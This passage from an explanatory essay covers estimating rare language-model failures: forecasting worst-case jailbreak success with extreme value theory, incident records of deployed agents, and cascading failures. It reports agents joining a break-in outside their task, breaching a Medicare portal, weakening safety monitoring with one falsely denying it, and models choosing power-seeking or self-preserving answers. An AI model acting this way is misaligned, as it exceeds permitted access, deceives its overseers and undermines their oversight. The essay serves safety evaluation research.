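Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is nearly half the estimate.

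Both studies cover only tiny models, random prompts and single tokens, and a developer could simply block a dangerous token. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence and say the estimates do not certify that a model is safe. They also point to Angell and colleagues (2026), who study a more realistic problem, the chance that a model gives a harmful full response to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference, much as importance sampling does with prompts.

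### Forecasting from a small evaluation

A developer may care less about a model's overall failure rate than about its failure rate on the worst of the many queries that people will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this worst-case rate from a much smaller test. For each query they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in one answer to that query. This probability can be above zero even for queries that the model nearly always refuses.

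The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, −ln(−ln p) grows roughly in a straight line with ln n when n is large. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten worst queries in the test and extend it. In an imaginary case where −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in n, the forecast looks like this:

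| Number of queries n | −ln p | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

An evaluator who tested 1,000 queries would probably find none that worked more than a few percent of the time, but could still predict that one in 100,000 would work more than a third of the time. If the trend behind that prediction continued forever, the worst query's probability of working would approach 1 without reaching it.

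Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the observed value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

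Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test with sampled responses, Jones and colleagues predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half, and were correct 75% of the time. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, though such answers may not match what a model does when it acts freely.

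The method requires elicitation probabilities above zero. The softmax gives a specific sentence such a probability even if no sample has contained it. When using sampled responses instead, the researchers had to draw 100 answers per query, and 500 when fewer than ten queries had produced a failure.

The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. This is doubtful when people deliberately look for weaknesses, and ordinary users may also find new uses for a model. The tests reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would require six, and these results don't show whether the line stays straight that far.

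### Records of use

Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial prompts. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Großmann describes a break-in involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR called the break-in a misalignment incident. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on, and one cited its peers' participation as a reason.

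One confirmed case refutes the claim that agents never act outside their instructions. Calculating a failure rate from the 19 cases would also require knowing the number of uses and the share of failures that people noticed and published. The table shows the rates that 19 cases would imply under different assumptions about both.

| Number of agent tasks | If the record is complete | If it contains 1 failure in 100 |
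|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.9 in 100,000 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| 100 million | 1.9 in 10 million | 1.9 in 100,000 |
| 10 billion | 1.9 in a billion | 1.9 in 10 million |

The results differ by a factor of a million. When agents copy one another, it is unclear whether an incident counts as one failure or many.

The dates do not show a trend either. Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but the lack of later ones could mean that the agents improved or that later cases had not yet been reported. For example, according to Information Age, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear about it until September.

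Some failures can also make the record of failures less reliable. ABC News reported that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied it. If failures like these make later ones harder to notice, the number of known cases can fall while the true rate rises.

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

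This judgement is about the risk of catastrophe and does not include a failure rate. Risk also depends on how much damage a model can do. A model that misbehaves fairly often could pose little risk if it can't do much damage, and a more capable model could pose a higher risk without misbehaving more often.

### Near-perfect behaviour at scale

Großmann argues that making failures rare may not be enough to make AI safe, because failures add up over millions of uses even at a tiny rate, one failure can spread to other systems, and competition may favour systems that perform well at the expense of safety. Großmann also concedes that many applications do not need perfect behaviour, which is consistent with the earlier calculation of tolerable failure rates.

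A failure rate measured on isolated uses doesn't account for failures that cause other failures, which makes spreading a stronger objection than repeated use. Suppose each failure causes an average of 0.9 further failures, for example because other agents copy it. The total is then 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times the original number, so the running example's 460 failures in a billion uses become 4,600. If each failure causes one or more others on average, the expected total has no limit as long as there are more systems to reach, however low the original rate. Großmann cites experiments by Han and colleagues (2025) which suggest that deviations can spread among agents that keep adapting. Predicting the total therefore requires an estimate of how many further failures each one causes in real use, in addition to an accurate failure rate for a single system.
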